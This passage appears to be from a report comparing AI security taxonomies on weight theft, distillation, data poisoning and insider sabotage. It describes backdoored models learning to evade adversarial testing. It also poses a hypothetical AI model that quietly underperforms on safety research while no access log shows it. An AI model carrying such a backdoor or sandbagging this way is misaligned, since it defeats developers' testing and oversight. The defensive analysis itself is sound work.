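RAND's rule for including an attack also differed from OWASP's. RAND accepted an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. The rule therefore covers some of the hazards that public incident records miss. Readers can't check the cases that were not public, though RAND says it relied on such testimony for only a few advanced attacks.

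RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Most would also threaten a bank or an embassy. Attackers can exploit software flaws, guess passwords, plant a listening device, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Seven vectors involve physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Only five are specific to AI, including model extraction and model distillation, which work through the model's answers. RAND thus put imitating a model and copying its weights in one list, as OWASP had done in 2023, but gave each method its own entry.

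This mix helps explain why lists of risks so easily omit weight theft. Machine learning specialists can leave most of it to ordinary cybersecurity, as NIST did. RAND considered organising its list around MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS but chose not to, because it wanted to focus on protecting weights from theft.

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that nobody knew how feasible the attacks specific to AI were. Six months later, OWASP's new edition kept extraction, one of those attacks, and removed insiders, even though its entry on Unbounded Consumption lists the RAND study as a reference. That choice may still be right for application builders, many of whom hold no weights, but the entry is a poor guide to how weights are likely to be stolen from a frontier developer.

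### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
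| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For the hospital example, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. At SL2 a company has guarded data centres, encrypted weights and logs of all sensitive activity, but RAND doesn't count on SL2 to stop insiders, whom it calls one of the biggest remaining risks. The access controls that remain in OWASP's 2025 entry, which give each person only the permissions the job requires, already appear in RAND's SL1. They keep out people who don't need the weights for their work, but they don't stop an employee whose job requires access from stealing them.

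At SL3, the company reduces the number of people who can copy the weights. Researchers can still run and study the model, but only through software that makes it hard to copy the weights out. More than one person must approve sensitive actions, and outside experts test whether an insider could get around the controls.

Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights lowers the risk of theft, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose each person with this access has a 1 in 2,000 chance of copying the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With ten people, it is about 0.5%. The real figures are unknown, and the reduction may be smaller if a spy can choose whom to bribe, because the spy will look for the weakest of the ten.

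At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which slows theft because the file is so large. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy. At one megabyte per second, it takes more than eleven days, which gives the company time to notice. The model's answers are text and need far less capacity, so such a limit can barely affect customers. The limit does little to protect the architecture, which RAND says an engineer could memorize.

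RAND says these levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and acknowledges that experts disagree about which real systems would meet them. Unless a developer lets outsiders check, its claim to have reached SL3 is therefore its own interpretation. The definitions still help in interpreting companies' promises. For example, the standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, so on that point it promised less than RAND's SL3.

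### Leaks on record

By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be taken back. The first was Meta's LLaMA. Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them in February 2023, and by early March anyone could download them from the internet. The second was a model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024 and attributed it to an employee of an early customer.

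Both leaks came from copies that Meta and Mistral had already given to others, so encrypted storage and a slow connection at either developer would not have prevented them. RAND includes customers' own computers among the places where weights need protection, but a list limited to the developer's premises would not have covered either leak. Nor would OWASP's example of a disgruntled employee, if readers think only of their own staff. The developer's best protection is to decide carefully who gets a copy. A hidden mark in each copy can help identify the source after a leak.

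These cases show that developers can't recall weights once they leak, but they are weak evidence of the damage a theft could do, because Mistral described the leaked model as an old one and Meta went on to publish LLaMA's successors itself. The public record is short, but that isn't very reassuring, because RAND warns that skilled intruders often go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

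### Distillation and governments

Model extraction, usually under the name of distillation, has become a subject of dispute between states. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

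Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. Whether a particular case counts as theft depends largely on permission, which a tester can't determine from the questions and answers. Using "model theft" for all such copying in a taxonomy would therefore mean taking a position in this dispute, while "model extraction" describes the method and leaves the legal question open.

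The two sides also disagree about how much distillation achieves. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Settling this would require comparing models trained with and without answers from American models, which only the Chinese companies could easily do.

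OWASP's advice to set quotas still makes sense for the firm behind the hospital's assistant, because an imitator could use the assistant to query the model for free, leaving the firm to pay for every question. But the firm sees only its own traffic, and a developer sees only the accounts on its own service. If an imitator spreads its questions over several developers, each may see nothing unusual, and they would have to share their records, or give them to a government, to discover the pattern.

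## Sabotage during training

Someone who can change a model's training data or training code can alter the model that every customer later uses, whereas a thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged. The backdoor in the hospital example is one possible result of such sabotage. A saboteur could also make the model worse in general, bias its answers on one subject, or ruin a training run after weeks of computing.

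### Where the interference comes from

The table separates four sources of interference, which differ in what they can change and in who could notice.

| Source | What can change | When the effect appears | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who publish on the web | Some of the text or images that the developer collects | After the next training run that includes them, perhaps months later | The developer, when it filters the data |
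| Compromised suppliers | Datasets, ready-made models and software that others build on | When the buyer opens the file, or later, when a trigger appears | The supplier; the buyer, if it can compare the file with a clean original |
| Insiders at the developer | Data that has already passed the filters, training code, settings, finished weights | At once if a training run fails, otherwise in use | Colleagues and security staff, from records of changes |
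| AI systems that take part in research | The data, code or tests they work on, and the quality of their own work | When staff or other models rely on the work | Staff who check the work, or software that monitors the system |

Outsiders can sabotage training without access to the developer's systems, because the developer itself collects the material they supply. Spammers made at least four large attempts between November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter, according to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a survey of research and incidents. The survey also cites a calculation that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for $60. The smaller collection had about 400 million images, so 0.01% of it would have been about 40,000 images.

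Suppliers matter because one altered file can reach many buyers. In an exercise that MITRE recorded in 2023, researchers found more than 8,000 private software repositories accidentally exposed to the internet. About 70% allowed visitors to change the contents, and the repositories held over 1,000 different AI models. Anyone who replaced one of those models could have affected every firm that later downloaded it.

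Some malicious model files don't alter a model's behaviour. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported that the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads, contained a program that stole passwords. This was ordinary malware, which ordinary security software has a fair chance of catching. Such software can't recognise a backdoor in a model's weights, because the weights are only numbers.

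An insider can make changes after the developer has filtered its data, so even good filters offer little protection against insiders. An intruder can gain the same access with a stolen password or through an account that has more permissions than it needs. A developer that opens a malicious dataset may also give an outsider an insider's access. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that such a dataset had run its own code on one of the platform's processing computers.

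AI systems belong in the table because they now do part of the research at the largest developers, which is why METR studied how much they speed it up at Anthropic. They can write training code, produce examples for other models to learn from and grade other models' answers. A system with an engineer's permissions can alter whatever the engineer can. It can also do damage by doing its own work badly.

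### How much poisoned data is enough

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study that tested this. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of them were enough at every model size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

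As a simplified example, suppose one developer trains a model on 10 million documents and another on a billion. If an attacker needed to poison 0.01% of the data, that would mean 1,000 documents for the first model and 100,000 for the second. If 250 documents are enough for either model, the attacker needs only 0.0025% of the first dataset and 0.000025% of the second, and the second developer gains no protection from its additional data.

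The study covers a narrow case, though. Anthropic described the gibberish backdoor as "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models", and Vectra AI had found no replication by August 2026. A fixed number of documents may not be enough to teach a model more complicated behavior, such as ignoring a firm's instructions while appearing to follow them. This caveat is easily overlooked. IT Pro introduces *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) by saying that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, and "mislead" covers much more than gibberish.

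A 2025 study in Nature Medicine replaced a tiny share of the training text with medical misinformation and then counted harmful answers. The attack used no trigger, so the damage could appear in any relevant conversation.

| Size of model | Share of training text replaced | Increase in harmful answers over a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.01% | 11.2% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% | 7.2% |
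| 4 billion weights, misinformation about vaccines only | 0.001% | 4.8% |

These figures are increases, and Vectra AI warns that people often misquote them as the share of answers that were wrong. The increases are modest, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a hospital choosing by benchmark scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean model.

Both studies measure what an attacker could achieve, not how often anyone tries. Vectra AI looked for a figure on how often poisoning happens in several large industry surveys and found none. One of them, a 64-page cybersecurity report from the World Economic Forum and Accenture, doesn't contain the word "poison". MITRE labels training data poisoning as "realized" in ATLAS, so the technique has appeared in actual incidents, but its frequency is unknown.

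### Testing for an unknown trigger

Suppose the firm behind the hospital's assistant tests the model on 10,000 typical emails and it handles them all correctly. By a standard statistical rule, the firm can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such emails. This is good evidence about ordinary errors, which occur more or less at random, but almost none about a backdoor, because whoever planted it could choose a phrase that typical emails never contain and then send that phrase on purpose.

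The firm can't realistically guess the phrase either. There are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, ways to pick five words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. A tester might succeed sooner if the model also reacts to phrases that resemble the trigger, but the firm can't know whether it does.

A developer can examine more, since it holds the weights, the training data and often earlier versions of the model. It can look for training examples that had an unusual influence on certain answers, or for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. Vectra AI still considers detection after training unreliable. A customer who accesses the model through an API can't use these methods.

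Further training can even make the tests less informative. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. When researchers did this to deliberately backdoored models in a 2024 experiment, the models learned to recognise their real triggers more precisely. They then behaved well on the testers' inputs but kept the backdoor, so a clean test result could give false reassurance.

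If someone finds a backdoor, no small update will reliably remove it. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, lists the options as rechecking the data, retraining the model or replacing it. Harang knows of no good remedy for a model trained on bad data except retraining it from scratch and distributing new weights.

Contamination can outlast its source even in a much simpler system. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), describes an experiment with an assistant that looks up a refund policy in a document store. Someone changed the policy to a false 180-day period, and the owner later withdrew the false version. All five test queries still retrieved the false period until the owner rebuilt the searchable copy. Rebuilding a document store takes little work, but a developer that withdraws a poisoned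 document after training has to rebuild the model.

The customer's best protection is therefore to check what the model produces. In the medical study, the researchers compared models' answers with a structured database of biomedical knowledge and caught 91.9% of the harmful content, without knowing how anyone had poisoned the model. The reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, implies that about one alarm in five was false. The method also needs a reliable record of correct answers. The hospital has no such database for its bookings, but the clerk who confirms cancellations can compare each one with the patient's request.

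### Access control in OWASP's poisoning entries

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* treats data that arrives already contaminated as the main danger. It describes the risk as particularly high with external sources, and says a backdoor can make a model a "sleeper agent" that is hard to detect by testing. Its ten remedies include tracing where data came from, vetting vendors, filtering out suspicious examples, recording changes to datasets and monitoring training for anomalies.

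None of the ten limits who may change the training data. The entry does recommend access controls, but these restrict which data sources the model may use. They don't stop an employee from editing an approved source. Recording changes helps someone find the alteration later if the saboteur can't also edit the record and somebody reads it.

Harang called this a "significant omission" and considers access control on training data the most important remedy, because cleaning a dataset achieves little if someone can contaminate it again. Harang also doubts one of the remedies that OWASP did include, the automatic detection of anomalous examples, because Harang knows of no demonstration that it works at scale.

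Harang also complains that the entry isn't clearly separate from Supply Chain and that one of its scenarios is really a prompt injection. OWASP also recommends testing a model's robustness with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". Federated learning trains a model on data that stays on many separate computers, which protects privacy but doesn't test robustness. OWASP's own AI Exchange lists it as a way to reduce the risk of all the data leaking.

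A firm that rents its model can reasonably treat training data as something that comes from elsewhere. But OWASP's entry also covers fine-tuning, and a firm that fine-tunes a published model has its own training set. Its programmers could, within hours, restrict who can edit that data. Harang's criticism therefore holds even if the list should stay at the application level.

The 2026 edition describes the threat more broadly. Invicti reports that the entry now "absorbs fine-tuning subversion", which presumably means the misuse of fine-tuning. OWASP's new definition, as Vectra AI quotes it, covers cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". This would include an employee who tampers with a fine-tuning set or a weights file, as well as an unsafe automated process that nobody intended as an attack.

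The remedies seem to have changed less. Eric searched the 2026 countermeasures for measures such as giving people and programs only the access they need. The poisoning entry fitted only marginally, through sandboxing and anomaly detection, and otherwise dealt with data governance. Data governance can include rules about who may change a dataset, so the new edition may contain some. But Eric was looking for such rules, and would probably have counted the entry in full if access control were its main remedy. The 2026 edition therefore probably fixes the description of the threat but not the omission that Harang considered most serious.

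### The same hazard in other lists

Other lists include the missing remedy. MITRE's ATLAS recommends seven measures against training data poisoning, including controlling access to stored models and data. OWASP's AI Exchange calls for separating especially sensitive data within the development environment. The 2026 list's appendix refers readers to ATLAS, but according to Vectra AI, the appendix names only the tactics involved in poisoning, so readers have to find the right technique and its remedies themselves.

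NIST's taxonomy separates attacks by the access they require, so its category for attackers who control training data can include both an outsider whose website supplies some of the data and an engineer with an administrator's password. The developer needs to filter the data to guard against the outsider and restrict editing to guard against the engineer.

The frontier frameworks come closest to addressing sabotage by insiders, but their security measures mainly prevent people from copying the weights. A developer could make its weights almost impossible to steal and still let hundreds of employees add training examples. RAND's five levels measure protection against theft, so reaching a high level doesn't show that a developer's training is safe from tampering.

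Developers' frameworks cover interference by AI systems better than application lists do. OWASP's poisoning entries cover attackers and faulty processes, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so neither helps much with a research assistant that interferes with its own developer's work. Anthropic's framework lists sabotage by misaligned models as a severe risk, and OpenAI studies models that undermine safeguards. A hospital that reads only the application lists would not learn that AI developers consider such interference a hazard.

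### Sabotage inside the developer

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, made the best-known accusation against an insider. In October 2024, it announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. Online reports had claimed that the interference affected more than 8,000 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were not affected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

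Most of what is publicly known comes from ByteDance, the employer. The dismissal and lawsuit show that ByteDance believed it had a case, but its accusations are not court findings. ByteDance says the interference disrupted research, and nobody has reported that it placed a backdoor in a product. This is the kind of sabotage colleagues are most likely to notice, because their experiments stop working. An insider who wanted to plant hidden behaviour would try to keep training running normally, so the known cases probably underrepresent sabotage that doesn't disrupt training.

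An AI system that takes part in research could do damage that is harder to notice. Suppose a model does worse work on safety research without telling anyone, and completes 10% of the graded items in tasks meant to make AI safer but 16% in equally hard tasks meant to make models more capable.

A single failure gives a researcher little reason to be suspicious, because the model fails on 84% of items even on the capability tasks. Software that checks for forbidden actions may also find nothing, because the model takes none.

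A developer needs a large, deliberate experiment to detect such a gap, which no access log would show. In a rough calculation that assumes independent results, the developer grades 100 items of each kind. Even if the model treats both kinds alike, a difference of six points or more would arise by chance about one time in five. With 1,000 items of each kind, it would arise less than one time in 10,000.

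Whether this would count as sabotage depends on the definition. One reason to call it sabotage is that the model has legitimate access to research work, does it worse than it could and hides this. The consequences could also resemble those of sabotage by an employee. If safety researchers conclude from the model's poor attempts that a promising method doesn't work, they may drop it, and the next model will lack a protection it could have had.

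On the other hand, the model hasn't corrupted anyone's training data or code, and withholding effort is different from interference. The gap in scores also isn't enough to identify the cause. The model might be pursuing a hidden goal, or its training might have left it with a habit of giving up on certain kinds of task.

Such a gap would justify calling the behaviour underperformance, but not training-time sabotage. A taxonomy that defines sabotage by intent would therefore exclude the case until someone established why the model behaved this way. A taxonomy that sorts hazards by their effect on the developer could include it immediately, and would lead a developer to run the same comparison on each new model.

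### Whether sabotage needs an AI category

In *Securing AI*, the security architect Haller (2024) raises a serious objection to treating insider sabotage as an AI risk. Haller argues that poisoning matters for public training data but much less for a company's internal data, where it resembles the fraud and database sabotage that companies faced before AI. Criminals also want quick money, and stealing data for ransom usually pays better than corrupting a model. Haller would therefore secure ordinary computers and tools before studying attacks on models.

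Haller is right about most of the measures. To stop an employee from altering training data, a developer limits who can change it, requires a second person's approval and keeps records that the employee can't edit. Banks have done all three for decades. Vectra AI likewise advises security teams to watch who can write to the data, since an intruder leaves the same traces getting there as in any other break-in. A developer that neglected these basics and bought special software to find backdoors would be spending its money badly.

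Unauthorised changes are much harder to detect and repair in a model's weights than in a database. If an employee falsifies a bank balance, an accountant can compare it with receipts and restore the correct figure. No such record exists for a model's weights, because nobody knows what each number should be, and a single training example can slightly change billions of them. A developer should therefore spend relatively more on preventing unauthorised changes.

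The security department also has to know what to protect. A general standard will cover customer records and financial systems, but it probably won't mention fine-tuning data or the program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A small change to either can alter how the finished model behaves. An AI category can list these assets in a few lines and leave passwords and logs to the standards that already cover them.

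Haller's argument about money doesn't cover everyone who might interfere. A resentful employee may want only to do damage, and a state may value a hidden weakness in a model that its rivals use. A model that underperforms may have no aim like a criminal's. Access controls still limit which files an AI system can change, just as they do for an employee. But a model can do poor work without exceeding its permissions, and a security team looking for unauthorised changes would find none.

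## Whether combining the lists closes the gaps

An AI category that leaves passwords and logs to existing standards works well for a security team that also follows those standards. One can defend narrow lists in a similar way. On this view, OWASP needn't mention an insider at the model's developer if another organisation's list does, because only the combined set has to be complete.

According to *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's top-ten lists each cover "only slices" of the threats to AI. Cisco responded by writing another taxonomy, meant to span them all. OWASP has kept its lists separate and published tables that connect them to other frameworks. Either approach closes the gaps only if each hazard appears on some list and the people who could act on it find that list.

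### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one taxonomy to those of another. To make one, an editor reads each definition in the starting list and searches the other framework for the same hazard or for safeguards against it. A hospital security chief who already follows one framework can then look up what it offers against a newly listed risk.

Appendix A of OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names eight of them. Five of those eight classify hazards or weaknesses: OWASP's own lists for agents and for data security, MITRE's ATLAS and ATT&CK, and the Common Weakness Enumeration. The others are two NIST documents on managing AI risk and a matrix of safeguards from the Cloud Security Alliance.

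A month later, OWASP published a much larger table, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). It matches 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 possible pairings. OWASP suggests that organisations use the table to "assess coverage gaps".

Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version of the crosswalk that takes 41 vulnerabilities from three OWASP lists and shows which safeguards in a given framework address each one. A web tool lets users tick the frameworks they follow and see which vulnerabilities remain uncovered. A gap here is only an OWASP entry without a safeguard, so a firm could close every gap and still be exposed to a hazard that OWASP never listed. The tool does label a score based on ticked boxes alone as "Self-Assessed".

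### Hazards without a row

What a crosswalk can reveal depends on where it starts. Suppose an editor compares list A with list B.

| Lists that include the hazard | Crosswalk that starts from A | Crosswalk in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A match | A match |
| Only A | A row without a match, so readers can see the gap in B | The same |
| Only B | No row | An unmatched entry from B, so readers can see the gap in A |
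| Neither | No row | No row |

Appendix A has a row for each of OWASP's ten entries, and none of them covers an employee who copies a model's weights. Adding more frameworks would only add columns, so the theft would still have no row. A reader might still find it by chance. An editor could reasonably match Unbounded Consumption to "Model Exfiltration & IP Replication", an entry in OWASP's data security list, because both headings can include imitating a model. A reader who followed that link might then learn about other kinds of theft.

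The industry crosswalk does better because it starts from more lists. OWASP released the data security list in March 2026 with 21 risks, including the entry on model exfiltration and another on the poisoning of data, models and related files. Guilherme Junior's version already used all 21 as starting points. Combining lists closed a gap here, since model theft now has a row that a table built from the LLM list alone could not have included.

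OWASP has published a two-way comparison of its agentic list with AIUC-1, a certification framework for AI systems. It identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, such as the identity of agents and their containment while they run. This is useful, but the comparison could reveal those weaknesses only because OWASP's list covers these areas. If both documents omit restrictions on who can edit training data, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

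Editors also have to compare definitions, because the same term can describe different attacks. In OWASP's AI Exchange, for example, "model exfiltration" means model extraction, which requires no access to the weights. When someone breaks into a live system and steals the weights, OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* describes the theft as "direct" to distinguish it from extraction.

### References to an entry that no longer exists

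Crosswalks also go out of date when one of the lists changes. RAND's online *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published on 12 February 2026, offers safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life. On its deployment page, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, all six safeguards for model weights cite "LLM10: Model Theft", an entry OWASP had dropped in November 2024.

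The full table in RAND's *Deploy* lists 19 safeguards for model weights, and 16 of them cite the old entry. The table also cites two other entries by their 2023 numbers. A reader who looked up the three numbers in a later edition would find unrelated risks.

| RAND's reference | Same number in OWASP's 2025 edition | Same number in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03: Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
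| LLM05: Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM10: Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

The loss of OWASP's entry does little harm to someone who starts with RAND's guide. Encrypting weights, isolating the servers that hold them and controlling who enters the building are still good advice, whichever OWASP number is listed beside them. RAND sorted its safeguards by what they protect, so removing the entry didn't displace them. All 16 safeguards also cite "ML05: Model Stealing Attack", from a separate OWASP list on machine learning.

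A reader who starts from OWASP's current list is worse off, because no entry leads to 15 of the 16 safeguards. Their only reference to the LLM list is Model Theft, which is no longer an entry. Deleting the outdated references would leave those safeguards with no link to OWASP's most popular list, and replacing "LLM10" with its current title would produce nonsense. To update the guide, an editor would need to find where each list now covers the hazard, which is most of the work of making a new crosswalk.

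### Pooling 74 frameworks

Researchers can also pool the contents of the lists instead of linking them in pairs. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the current MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 sources. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) lists nine sources added in December 2025, including a framework for managing frontier AI risks from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and a paper on the risks of AI agents that run scientific experiments. The database therefore isn't limited to applications.

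*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts each risk by subject, into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, and by cause. The causal codes record who or what causes the risk, whether on purpose, and when. The shares it reports are for an edition with 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Code | Shares of the 1,612 risks |
|---|---|
| Cause | Human 39%, AI system 41%, other or unclear 20% |
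| Intent | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, unspecified 31% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, unspecified 25% |

The journal article's summary does not update these percentages, but the timing shares can't have changed much. Even if all 113 additional risks arose before deployment, the pre-deployment share would rise only from 13% to about 19%, assuming the earlier entries kept their codes.

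The figures suggest that writers pay more attention to systems in use, but they don't show that the literature neglects what happens inside developers, because the timing code is a poor substitute for the unit of analysis. An employee can copy the weights of a model that customers have used for a year, which makes the theft a post-deployment risk even though only the developer could have prevented it. Somebody who plants a backdoor acts before deployment, but a framework may describe only the harm that follows. The researchers coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation, so the same backdoor can have different codes in different entries. The causal codes also distinguish humans from AI systems but don't record which organisation the humans work for.

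Counts also depend on how finely each author divides a subject. Risks from interactions between AI agents make up 3% of the entries and appear in 5% of the documents, while unequal performance across groups of people makes up only 1% of the entries but appears in 17% of the documents. This is presumably because a few authors split the multi-agent risks into many parts. Neither count measures how often a harm occurs or how severe it is.

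Incident counts also can't show whether writers worry too much about the period before release, because incidents inside a developer often stay out of public databases. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified only 2% of reported incidents as pre-deployment, compared with 13% of the risks in the literature, but missing reports could explain some of that difference.

The repository offers better evidence on whether a handful of lists is enough. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. A reader who combines several documents will quickly find the common subjects but may miss the rare ones. Security weaknesses and attacks appear in 37% of the documents, or about 24 of the 65, so someone who picked ten at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing the subject. Only about three documents discuss risks from interacting agents,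 and the same reader would have about a 60% chance of missing all three.

Readers don't choose documents at random. They may do better than chance by looking for documents on different subjects, or worse by choosing ten that copy from each other. A subdomain can also count as covered when some of its hazards are missing. For example, a document counts as covering security attacks even if it discusses only malicious prompts and never mentions theft or training data.

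The pool is still a good place for someone writing a new list to look for omissions. About 210 of its 1,612 risks are coded as pre-deployment, few enough to read in a day or two. A programmer with an hour for training doesn't have time for that, but the editor of a list for programmers could read them and decide which to include and which to refer elsewhere.

### A scheme that starts from what needs protection

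OWASP already has a scheme that covers more of the developer's work. Its *AI Security Overview* introduces the AI Exchange, which covers every kind of AI, including language models. Rob van der Veer founded the Exchange in 2022, and it now has more than 300 pages and over 170 authors.

Its central table, the AI Security Matrix, lists things worth protecting and where an attacker could reach each one. An attacker can breach a model's secrecy by collecting its outputs through normal use, breaking into the system where it runs, or taking it from the development environment. They can attack the integrity of its behaviour through the training data, the development environment and the supply chain, among other places. Omissions are easier to notice in this arrangement than in a top-ten list, because if someone filled in the theft of a running model but not theft from the development environment,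 the table would have a blank cell.

The countermeasures also cover the developer's organisation. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends encryption, source code protection and screening of development staff. These would all help against the employee who sells the weights, though screening can't identify everyone who will later become dishonest.

The OWASP AI Exchange has a series of questions about the reader's own system that select the threats that apply, so the programmers for whom the top ten is written don't have to read all 300 pages. A firm that rents its model can skip the details of training but still learns that somebody has to protect the training data, because the Exchange tells it to distinguish its own safeguards from those it must require of a supplier. This approach is probably the best reply to the argument that only short lists are usable, but it depends on the firm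 answering the questions correctly, which takes more knowledge than reading ten headings.

The Exchange also has limits. It concentrates on AI-specific assets, such as training data and weights, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest of their security. It describes attackers who want to disclose, deceive or disrupt. Its pages on agents mention goal drift, the gaming of success measures and "agent escape", in which an agent exceeds its permitted tools or scope. But the matrix has no row for a model that leaves a test environment without an attacker's help.

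### The four hazards in five schemes

The hospital example tests whether the combined lists are complete. In the table, "named" means an entry or requirement clearly covers the hazard, and "implied" means a reader could reach it by applying a broader entry or requirement. The fifth scheme is SB 53, California's law for frontier developers.

| Scheme | Instructions hidden in an email | Employee copies the weights | Backdoor added in training | Unreleased model leaves its test |
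|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Named | Absent | Named | Absent |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Named | Absent | Named | Absent |
| MITRE ATLAS | Named | Implied | Named | Absent |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| SB 53 | Absent | Named | Implied | Named if the harm could be catastrophic |

Some of these marks are debatable. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list still recommended access controls for stored models, so a lenient reader might mark the theft "implied" rather than "absent". A hazard marked "named" may also come with weak advice. Harang found, for example, that OWASP's poisoning entry omitted control over who can edit training data.

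Every column contains at least one "named", and together the five schemes cover the first three hazards well. The fourth has a gap. SB 53 covers catastrophes, and the AI Exchange comes close only in its pages on agents, so neither covers a model that breaks into a few companies' computers during a test. Checking the schemes against these four hazards is also an easier test than it looks, because specialists already knew about all four. Combining existing lists cannot show how many hazards nobody has written down yet.

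For weight theft, then, the problem is mostly which list people use. The developer's security staff can find detailed advice from RAND, and the law requires the largest developers to address the subject. The hospital's security chief is more likely to come across the LLM list. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours. OWASP describes a top ten as "more for awareness" on the AI Exchange's site and warns there that the LLM list is intentionally incomplete, but a security chief who has downloaded only the list won't see that warning.

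Downloads measure interest rather than use, and OWASP gives no comparable figure for the AI Exchange. The Exchange may also reach people who never open it, because its authors contributed 70 pages to each of two standards, a planned international one on AI security and a draft European one for the AI Act. But finding the right document is a known problem. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) warns that useful work on adopting AI can "easily be lost in the sea of collective AI efforts".

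OWASP could therefore refer readers of its LLM list to the AI Exchange for hazards at the developer. Adding the Exchange to Appendix A would help a hospital ask its supplier about stolen weights and poisoned training data. The Exchange has no entry for an unreleased model that escapes and does less than catastrophic damage, so OWASP would have to write one first.

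## What revisions of older security taxonomies show

OWASP has often added entries when revising its lists. Its oldest list, the Top 10 for web applications, dates from 2003 and reached its eighth edition in 2025. For most editions, OWASP has published notes on what it added, merged or dropped, so a reader can follow a hazard over two decades and find out whether anyone dealt with it while it was off the list.

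### How configuration left the web list and came back

The tenth entry in 2004 was insecure configuration management. A hospital's web server has this problem if, for example, it still accepts the manufacturer's default password. An intruder can then log in as the administrator even if the application's code contains no mistakes.

OWASP dropped its configuration entry in 2007 and has given two different reasons. According to *Top 10 2007-Methodology* (2007), the editors started from MITRE's 2006 vulnerability trend figures, in which configuration ranked 29th, too low to include. In *Top 10 2010-Release Notes* (2010), OWASP instead said it dropped the entry because configuration "wasn't considered to be a software issue".

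The ranking can't fully explain why OWASP dropped configuration, because the editors overruled the data elsewhere in the same edition and could have kept configuration if they had thought it belonged. They added cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. CSRF ranked 36th, below configuration, but the editors thought it was more common than its rank suggested and too dangerous to leave out. They also removed buffer overflows and related errors, which held three places in MITRE's top ten.

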